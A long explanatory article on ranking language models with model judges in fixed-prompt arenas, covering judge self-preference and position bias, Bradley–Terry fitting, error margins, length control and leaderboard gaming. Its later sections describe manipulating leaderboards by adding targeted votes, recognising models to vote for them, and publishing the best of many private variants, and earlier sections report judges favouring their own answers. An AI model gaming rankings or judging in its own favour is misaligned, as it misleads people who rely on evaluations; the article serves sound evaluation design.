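One proposed explanation for self-preference is familiarity. Language models work by predicting text, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier work that linked self-preference to low *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Models from one developer often write alike, so a judge could also prefer text from its developer's other models.

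A strong model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best, which makes self-preference difficult to measure. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. Both judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher win rates reflected self-preference.

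Newer studies have the same problem with raw scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten judges gave to their own and to other models' work. The difference ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. However, telling a judge that an answer is or isn't its own does bias it, which is a good reason to strip names from the files.

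One way to separate self-preference from answer quality is to compare a judge's assessment of its own answers with other judges' assessments of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical questions and found self-preference in every judge, with the largest effects in two GPT models. The result depended heavily on the measure. One of the GPT models, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Because a strict judge gives low scores to all answers, including its own, the study relied mainly on ranks.

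For questions the judge gets wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing the judge's preference for its own answers with its preference for a similar model's equally wrong answers. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one 60% of the time, and the similar model's wrong answer 52% of the time. Then most of the problem is that the judge can't recognise the right answer, and only the difference of eight percentage points counts as self-preference.

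The surest way to avoid conflicts of interest is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the contest, but the best judges usually come from the developers of the leading models. An organiser can instead use judges from three developers. A match involves at most two developers, so at least one judge is always neutral. However, different pairs then get different judges, whose preferences may differ. An easier check is to recompute the ranking without each judge in turn and see whether models from that judge's developer drop.

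### Inconsistency between repeated runs

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same two responses in the same order. Models normally choose their words with some randomness, and a different opening sentence can lead the judge to pick a different winner. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Reasoning models can still vary at the lowest temperature setting.

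An organiser can measure the problem by sending the same comparison several times in the same order, with any stored replies switched off. Norman and colleagues did this for 16 judges at temperature 0 and found an average reliability of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 means perfect repetition. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that stability varied roughly 40-fold between judges and that verdicts changed most often when the answers were nearly equal.

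Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise, but for most arenas it isn't worth the money. *Pinned and Still Unstable* attributes the uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard mainly to the choice of prompts rather than to unstable verdicts. Using more prompts would reduce the uncertainty from both sources.

A judge can also be stable without being fair. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat reliability (0.992) and the worst position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, meaning it consistently repeated the same mistake.

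The developer may also update a hosted model without notice. Organisers should use a fixed version where one exists, save every verdict, and rejudge a few dozen old pairs before adding a new contestant.

### Pairwise verdicts or single scores

A judge can score answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Twenty models then need 20 calls per prompt instead of 190, and no call has to be repeated with the answers in reverse order. Scores can also show that every answer was bad. Whether they rank models as well as pairwise comparisons do depends on the judge and the material.

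The strongest results for pairwise judging come from images. *GenArena* (Li, Qu et al., 2026) tested judges on images and videos for which people had already recorded their preferences. Switching from scores to comparisons made the judges more accurate and more stable over five runs. The pairwise ranking of image-editing models had a correlation of 0.86 with the public arena's ranking, compared with 0.36 for the ranking from single scores. This comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the single scores came from other groups' published results.

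For text, Gao and colleagues found that a strong judge does slightly better scoring answers one at a time than comparing them in pairs, when both methods get the same number of calls. Weak judges did much better with pairs. They tended to give nearly every answer the same score, which made the answers hard to rank, but they could often still say which of two answers was better.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Single ratings ordered the papers about as well as pairwise comparisons did and took about a quarter as many calls. But 87 papers shared the highest rating, so the ratings couldn't identify a top 20. The ratings also varied between runs, with a reliability of only 0.417 across three runs on a larger set of papers, where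 1 would mean identical ratings.

Model judges may also be easier to distract when they compare answers in pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the losing answers in MT-Bench pairs to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer about four times as often when it compared answers in pairs as when it scored them individually.

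Part of that difference may come from how coarse the scores are. In a separate test with equally good answers, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. A judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its preference, even when it should. The rewriting may also have improved some answers. All four judges were open-weight models from 2024, so current judges may be harder to distract.

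| Study | What it measured | Pairwise | Single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GenArena* | Agreement with people on edited images, small Qwen judge | 83.7% | 58.3% |
| *GenArena* | Stability over five runs on the same images | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Gao and colleagues | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o as judge, all pairs | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gao and colleagues | The same, Llama-3.1-70B as judge | 0.93 | 0.69 |
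| Huang and Zhou | Rank correlation with human reviewers | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Preferences changed by a rewrite in style (lower is better) | 35% | 9% |

Pairwise verdicts are safer when the judge is a cheap model, when the task involves images, or when the answers are so good that they would all get the same score. With a strong judge and dozens of models, scoring each answer separately can give nearly the same ranking for much less money. In a pairwise arena, scoring a sample of the winning answers also shows whether they were any good.

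### Panels of judges

A panel replaces one judge with several, ideally from different developers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) popularised the idea, and its tests included the Arena-Hard prompts. Its panel of smaller, varied models could outperform a single large judge, with less bias towards any one model family.

A panel can vote on every comparison, but this costs as much as running all its judges. GDPval-AA instead uses one of its three judges for each comparison. This costs no more than using a single judge throughout, and the ranking still reflects different judges' preferences, but no other judge can correct a mistake in an individual comparison.

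Giving every judge an equal vote wastes some of a good judge's ability. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose estimating each judge's reliability along with the ranking, without any human labels. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the probability that judge *k* prefers item *i* to item *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

Here *s* is an item's strength, and σₖ describes how sharply the judge distinguishes between items. If two items differ in strength by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the stronger one with 88% probability, and a judge with σ = 2 with 62%. The method finds the strengths and σ values that best fit all the judges' probabilities. A judge that contradicts itself, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fits no ranking well, so it gets a high σ and less influence.

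The researchers tested this on eight small open-weight judges comparing summaries of news articles. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with equal weights and 0.505 with the new weights. Judges with a lower σ also tended to agree better with people. The gain from the new weights is small, and the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 alone. Their main benefit is that the organiser doesn't have to know beforehand which judge is best.

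The method needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models don't provide. It also rewards consistency, and a biased judge can be very consistent. If most of the panel shares a preference for long answers, the weighting can't remove it, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, and only outside evidence can show that the majority is wrong.

### Checking a judge against people

Organisers usually check a model judge against a sample of comparisons that people have judged. The sample should come from the arena's own prompts and include plenty of closely matched models, because agreement on easy pairs is weak evidence that the judge ranks the top models correctly. Two people should judge each pair independently, so that the organiser knows how often people agree. A sample of 200 pairs is large enough to reject a poor judge but too small to show which of two good judges is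 better.

The model judge then sees the same pairs in both orders, preferably several times. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, two different benchmarks and a measure of agreement corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. They found that judges with 79% to 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and attributed the gap to chance agreement.

Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two verdicts are equally common. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap comes from disagreement over ties. The kappas are also less alarming given that people in Zheng and colleagues' study had a kappa of about 0.45 with one another when ties were counted. Most of these judges therefore agreed with people about as well as another person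 would.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a valid ranking, because a judge's mistakes may favour one model. Suppose people give two models 50 wins each on 100 prompts. One judge agrees with them on 90 prompts, but all ten of its mistakes favour model X, so X scores 60% and gains a false lead of 70 Elo points. A second judge agrees on only 70 prompts, but its mistakes favour each model 15 times, so the result is still a correct 50–50. An organiser who looked only at agreement would choose the first judge, even though the second ranks the models correctly.

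Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. The judges that agreed most often with people on individual pairs did not always produce the best rankings. Performance also fell sharply for closely matched models. With GPT-4o judging the AlpacaEval prompts, agreement with Chatbot Arena's order was 25 points lower among only those models within about 40 Elo points of each other. An organiser should therefore check the ranking as well as the individual verdicts, and break down disagreements by model, subject, length and the judge's own model family.

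People and models can also make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone. Pairs with a known flaw help reveal such mistakes because the correct verdict doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw in one of them, such as an invented answer, a contradiction or a forgotten instruction. A judge got credit only if it chose the better conversation and identified both the faulty turn and the type of flaw, so a lucky guess was much less likely to count.

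An organiser can run a simpler version by changing one important fact in each of 50 good answers and asking the judge to compare each original with its altered copy. The error is easier to find than in a real arena, where two answers differ in many ways. A judge that often misses the error in this test is not reliable enough to rank models on accuracy.

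## From verdicts to a ranking

After the judging, the organiser has a list of comparisons, each with a prompt, two models and a verdict. The simplest way to rank the models is by win rate. If every pair was compared equally often, win rates are enough, and the Bradley–Terry model would produce the same order.

Win rates are misleading when models face different opponents, as they do under knockout or adaptive pairing. Suppose two equally good models each win 50% of their comparisons with strong opponents and 90% with weak ones. If strong opponents make up 80% of the first model's comparisons and 20% of the second's, the models' win rates are 58% and 82%.

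### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the opponents each model met. It predicts

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 (400 / ln 10) puts them on the Elo scale. The formula is older than its name. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, with Bradley and Terry rediscovering it in 1952.

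A program finds the strengths by starting with a guess and adjusting it until the actual verdicts, taken together, are as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. At the best fit, the formula predicts for each model the number of wins it actually had. A model that won 58% of its comparisons against strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one that won 58% against weak ones.

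The fit can fail in a small arena. If no comparisons connect two groups of models, the data don't determine the gap between the groups. If a model has won every comparison, raising its strength always improves the fit, so there is no best value. Software usually adds a small penalty on extreme strengths, but the model's rating then depends mostly on the penalty, so it is better to report that the model won every comparison.

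Chess-style Elo updates use the same curve but process the verdicts one at a time, so the final ratings depend on their order. For example, suppose two models start level and win five comparisons each, with a step size of 32. The first model ends about 50 points behind if its five wins come first, and about 50 points ahead if its five losses come first. Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, but the stored answers in a fixed-prompt arena don't change, and the order in which a program judges them carries no information about the models.

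*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) also lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with using Elo for language models. When Remeli and Hardt tried four methods on their benchmark questions, Bradley–Terry rankings had a higher average correlation with accuracy than those from win rates, Elo or TrueSkill, a rating system developed for video games.

### Ties and mistaken verdicts

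The basic formula covers only wins and losses. Most arenas, including GDPval-AA, count a tie as half a win for each side. Leaving ties out exaggerates leads, just as leaving out flipped verdicts does. If a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20, it leads by 70 Elo points when ties count as half-wins and by 120 when they are left out.

Some extensions of the model predict ties directly. In the 1967 Rao–Kupper model, a judge calls a tie whenever the difference between two answers falls below a threshold. If equal models tie 20% of the time, the formula predicts that models 240 points apart will tie 13% of the time. Ameli and colleagues applied this and a similar model to Chatbot Arena votes, and the predictions for ties were off by more than 10%. Letting the threshold vary with the models involved, instead of using one for every pair, reduced the error about a hundredfold. Counting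 ties as half-wins is usually good enough for a ranking, but the extended model is useful for estimating how often people would notice any difference between two models.

Random mistakes by judges shrink the measured gaps between models and limit how large a lead can appear. If a judge picks the worse answer 10% of the time, even a model whose answers are always better can't show a lead of more than about 382 points. Artificial Analysis corrects for this in AA-Briefcase with Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley–Terry that includes an estimate of the judge's reliability, calculated from past verdicts. Switching to this method changed the ratings but mostly preserved the order of the models.

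### When results don't fit one scale

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 60%. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, or a lead of about 70 Elo points. Adding the two leads multiplies the odds, giving 2.25 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time.

If A beats C only 55% of the time, a mismatch this large would happen by chance about one time in five with 50 independent verdicts per pair, but only about one time in seventy with 200. In the second case, the organiser should suspect that a single strength per model can't describe the results. Perhaps C is unusually good at the kinds of prompts on which A is weak. The judge may also be applying different standards, choosing between A and B on accuracy but between A and C on length.

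Preferences are *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C also means preferring A to C. In this example A still beats C, so there is no cycle, but the sizes of the leads don't add up. That is enough to make the ranking depend on the baseline model:

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 45%, B 40% | A, C, B |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, A 55% | B, A, C |

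Fitting all three results at once gives the order A, B, C, with gaps of about 35 points. The fitted strengths predict win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C. Each prediction is wrong by five percentage points, but the order agrees with all three direct comparisons.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for non-transitive preferences in judgments of 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. On individual prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent about 4% of the time when the models were far apart in performance and 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent over 20% of the time in every case. Position bias explained part of the inconsistency, and judging each pair in both orders reduced it for GPT-4-Turbo.

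Over the whole prompt set, the inconsistencies largely cancelled out and no three models formed a cycle, but smaller mismatches remained. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Even mismatches of this size can change exact ranks. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. Many of the changes may have been swaps between neighbouring models that were nearly equal. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, with an adjustment for length in both cases.

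Some baselines are much worse than others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as baselines on version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto and compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. With the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, about 5 of the 231 model pairs came out in a different order. With o3, the strongest model, about 21 did. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't separate the others.

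Son and colleagues placed new models fairly accurately with a top-ranked baseline, but they compared that method with a binary search, not with a weaker baseline. An organiser who has to use a baseline should probably pick a model from the middle of the ranking. Listing the pairs that the fitted ratings predict worst is also useful if the arena has direct results for many pairs. Several large errors involving the same model may point to an unusual mix of skills or a biased judge.

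### Margins of error

For a win rate near 50% from 1,000 independent verdicts, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The standard error measures the typical size of chance errors, and a 95% margin is about twice as wide. But an arena rarely has 1,000 independent verdicts. Suppose they come from 200 prompts, with five opponents on each. If the model misunderstood a prompt, it will probably lose to all five. If the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt is 0.5, the standard error becomes

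√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 × (1 + 4 × 0.5)) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

The 1,000 verdicts then contain as much information as 333 independent ones, so the 95% margin is about 37 Elo points, compared with 22 if the organiser ignores the correlation.

Even unlimited verdicts on these 200 prompts would only reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, while one verdict on each of 1,000 prompts would reduce it to 1.6.

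The easiest way to get a correct margin is to use random resampling, as Li and colleagues did to measure separability, but to draw whole prompts, each with all its verdicts. Drawing individual verdicts would treat them as independent and make the intervals too narrow. The program can also record each model's place every time it refits the ratings, so the leaderboard can show "second to sixth" instead of "fourth".

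GDPval-AA calculates its margins with the sandwich estimator, a formula based on how far the actual verdicts are from the fitted predictions. The formula can account for related verdicts if the organiser groups them. Verdicts on the same task can be related because each model's one submission can appear in several comparisons. Artificial Analysis doesn't mention grouping by task in its description of the method. If the company doesn't group them, its margins of about 26 points are probably too narrow.

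#### These prompts or others like them

The 2.7-point standard error describes how much the win rate might change with another 200 prompts of the same kind. If only the verdicts vary and the prompts and answers stay the same, the standard error is 1.1 points. A firm whose only routine tasks are the 200 in the arena could reasonably use the smaller figure. Most readers want to know how a model will do on requests outside the set, so they need the larger one. Neither figure applies to requests of a different kind, such as legal questions when the arena tested only coding.

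#### Comparing two models

It is too strict to treat two models as tied whenever their confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do. If two ratings each have an independent margin of 26 points, the margin on their difference is about 37 points, but the intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 52. A gap of 45 would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance, even though the intervals overlap. It is better to calculate the difference between the ratings each time the program resamples the prompts, which also accounts for both models having answered the same prompts.

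Detecting a small difference between two models takes many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted only the prompts on which the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. If one model does better on 55% of those prompts, an arena would need 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts separated an average pair of models, so the arena would need about 1,370 prompts in total. With the most informative baseline, it would need about 1,010, which is still more than the 750 in Arena-Hard-Auto.

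### Adjusting for length and style

AlpacaEval shows how strongly length can affect a ranking. It compares each model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo also serving as the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

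They then fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of winning = model + length + prompt

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the prompt term allows for prompts on which the baseline is especially strong or weak. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

where φ is how much length matters for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so a large difference in length doesn't count for much more than a moderate one. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets this term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

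Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on a prompt where its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.5. The length term is 0.5 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.38. Subtracting it from 0.41, the log-odds of a 60% chance, leaves about 0.03, so the adjusted chance of winning is 51%.

The adjustment moved some models a long way on the leaderboard of March 2024:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
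|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | Down 12 |

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models in common, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The verbosity test gave clearer evidence. After the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate was 51.6% with the detailed instruction and 41.9% with the concise one, a much smaller range than before.

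Length control didn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed the target length for a version of Llama 3 8B and moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The regression can also attribute the effect of quality to length. Dubois and colleagues truncated most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only good answers about as long as the baseline's. The short answers almost always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9%, when the actual rate was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the estimate to 12.2%.

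#### Style control in other arenas

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and found that the ranking changed after controlling for length and markdown, the codes that produce headings, lists and bold text. An arena can make this adjustment by adding the differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

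log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + *w* × (difference in style)

Each feature has its own weight *w*, which the program fits along with the strengths. Remeli and Hardt used answer length and counts of headings, bold passages and lists as features, and found that this method made little difference to rankings on questions with answer keys.

Version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto has a built-in length adjustment. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that this adjustment lowered a small Qwen model's score on the hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

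#### When length is a merit

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it contains. It found that length influenced judges mainly because longer answers contained more information. If the extra information helped the user, an adjustment that removes the effect of that information makes the ranking worse.

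A regression also can't separate length from quality when the two nearly always go together. In the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the better text 66.9% of the time, but they may have been responding to its length rather than its quality. The researchers then produced weaker texts that were longer than the better ones and asked people to judge again. This still didn't isolate length, because rewriting a text to a target length may also change its quality.

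The same problem affects other features of style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended Chatbot Arena's adjustment to cover emotional tone and warned that a positive tone may be linked to better answers in ways the data don't capture.

Length control estimates how models would rank if their answers were equally long. But users get answers of whatever length the model produces, and some want the detail while others have to scroll past it. An organiser should publish the rankings both with and without the adjustment. If a model drops sharply after the adjustment, a reader can look at some of its longer answers and judge whether the extra text was useful.

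### How a few verdicts can change the top rank

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated how few verdicts they could remove to change the top model. Their program estimates how much each verdict contributes to the leader's advantage over the runner-up and removes the most influential ones. It then refits the ratings to confirm that the order has changed.

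Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. One of them had lost those two votes to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Such upsets affect the ranking most because they are so far from the expected result.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the test and also tried reversing verdicts. The table shows how many changes each study needed to replace the leader:

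| Data | Verdicts | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

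Reversing a verdict often has about twice the effect of removing it, because it takes away a win and adds a loss. The two studies sometimes disagree because their searches use approximations and can miss a smaller set of verdicts that would change the ranking. The minimum number of verdicts needed may therefore be lower than either study reports.

These results are less alarming than they look. When two models are nearly level, a handful of verdicts will always decide which comes first, and the same is true in the basketball data. Both studies also searched for the most damaging changes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues instead changed up to 30 Chatbot Arena votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. They also tested a stricter condition, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took about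 13 times as many changes. If a leaderboard reports the top models as tied, two odd votes matter little unless someone casts them deliberately.

MT-Bench, which uses curated prompts, was the most robust of the language-model datasets in both studies. Displacing its leader, GPT-4, required removing 2.7% of the human verdicts, compared with 0.003% in Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's carefully written questions and expert judges are responsible. But MT-Bench also had only six models, with GPT-4 well ahead of the rest, whereas the Chatbot Arena data had 64 models, two of them nearly tied for first.

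The closer race for second place on MT-Bench supports this explanation. With the same prompts and judges, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed which model came second by removing 13 verdicts (0.4%). Curated prompts may still help, but a fair test would need the same models and judges on both kinds of prompts.

An organiser can run this check before publishing and read the most influential comparisons. In a fixed-prompt arena, the answers are still on file, so a second judge can review them. The organiser should also have a random sample rejudged in the same way, because correcting only the upsets that hurt the leader would favour the leader.

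### Adding models to an existing ranking

Because only the differences between ratings matter, organisers usually set the scale by fixing the rating of one model, the anchor. In the data Huang and colleagues used, the anchor was Mixtral-8x7B at 1114. AA-Briefcase fixes GPT-5.5, at its "medium" reasoning setting, at 1000. A model with many comparisons makes the best anchor, because chance errors in the anchor's results would shift all the other ratings together.

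Anchoring doesn't stop the other ratings from changing when a new model is added. In the earlier example, A leads B by 70 points before C is added. If B is the anchor, adding C's results reduces A's lead to 35 points, even though A and B haven't been compared again.

Removing a model can have a similar effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its comparisons from the Chatbot Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. The same test on MT-Bench didn't change the order.

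Some organisers therefore freeze a model's rating when they add it. A frozen score doesn't change when another company releases a model, which makes progress easier to follow. Artificial Analysis does this with the AA-Briefcase ratings in its main index. It converts each rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%, and it limits the result to between 0% and 100%.

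However, later evidence can't correct a frozen rating. Suppose A's rating is frozen at 70 points above B's, but a new fit reduces that lead to 35. If model D then joins at 50 points above B, the leaderboard will show A ahead of D, although the latest fit puts D ahead by 15 points.

AlpacaEval avoids some of this trouble because it compares every model with the same baseline. Dubois and colleagues fit each model separately and keep their estimates of prompt difficulty fixed, so a new model can't change the existing scores. They accept slightly less accurate difficulty estimates in return.

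For other arenas, a reasonable compromise is to keep the published ratings fixed for a few months, place new models among them, and then refit everything as a new version. The organiser should keep all the answers and verdicts so that a fixed-prompt arena can compare a new model with one whose developer has withdrawn it. An open arena can't do this because both models must answer each new prompt.

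## Which kinds of gaming fixed prompts prevent

*Gaming* means raising a model's rank without making the model more useful. Fixed prompts prevent some kinds of gaming but make others easier, because developers can prepare for questions that never change. Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where a high rank has been valuable enough that companies have worked to get one.

### Rigging the votes

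Anyone can vote in an open arena, so someone who can tell which model wrote an answer can repeatedly vote for a favourite. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because voters write their own prompts and can ask something that reveals the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found such attacks take few resources. It also lists Chatbot Arena's defences, including bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and checks for malicious users.

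An outsider can't delete other people's votes but can add new ones. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that adding nine well-chosen votes changed the leader in their Chatbot Arena data, where the top two models were almost tied. On MT-Bench, they found no way to displace the leader, even by adding 5% more verdicts.

Fixed prompts stop voters from asking questions that reveal a model's identity, but voters may still recognise its style. They can also learn which model produced a stored answer. Alibaba's AI Arena has preset prompts and lets anyone vote. If such a site reuses its pictures, someone who finds out which model made one can recognise it whenever it appears. Memorising answers helps less in an open arena, where most answers are new. An organiser who uses fixed prompts and lets the public vote should keep the answers unpublished until voting ends.

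Choosing the judges keeps outsiders from voting, and it would work just as well if the prompts changed every day. People can easily credit the fixed prompts instead, because most fixed-prompt arenas also choose their judges.

| | Anyone can vote | The organiser chooses the judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Visitors write the prompts** | Outsiders can ask revealing questions and vote on the answers | Outsiders can submit prompts that suit one model, but can't vote |
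| **The organiser fixes the prompts** | Outsiders can vote for a model whose style or stored answers they recognise | Outsiders can't influence the result, though a dishonest judge can |

Assigning pairs at random stops a dishonest judge from picking which models to see. If other judges see some of the same pairs, the organiser can also check whether one judge favours a particular model more than the others do.

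### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Developers can improve their rank without manipulating votes by testing private variants of their models. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected comparisons from Chatbot Arena and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for image understanding, and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developer.

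The site didn't require developers to publish the results of private tests, so a company could try many variants and release only the best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began asking questions after noticing one of these models appeared less often than its rivals.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January. It had also said that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that this missed the main problem, since a company could still pick its highest scorer and hide the other scores. He wanted each top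 score to have a footnote giving the number of variants tested and their results.

#### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

1.54 × 15 ≈ 23 points

The developer publishes a score 23 points too high without having improved anything. More variants add to the gain, but slowly:

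| Equally good variants tested | Average luck in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 points |
| 3 | 13 points |
| 10 | 23 points |
| 27 | 30 points |
| 50 | 34 points |

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about the size of this effect on the real site. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena started its simulation from real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena argued that the researchers had simply chosen how widely the scores varied and had not separated luck from real differences between variants.

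LMArena's figure is about right if luck is the only source of the gain. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high, or a little less if some votes are ties. But the site now lists models with as few as 1,000 votes. The standard error is then about 11 points, and the best of only ten variants would score 17 points too high.

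Singh and colleagues also tested this on the site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer who can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that probably reflects a real difference as well as luck.

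#### New prompts and old ones

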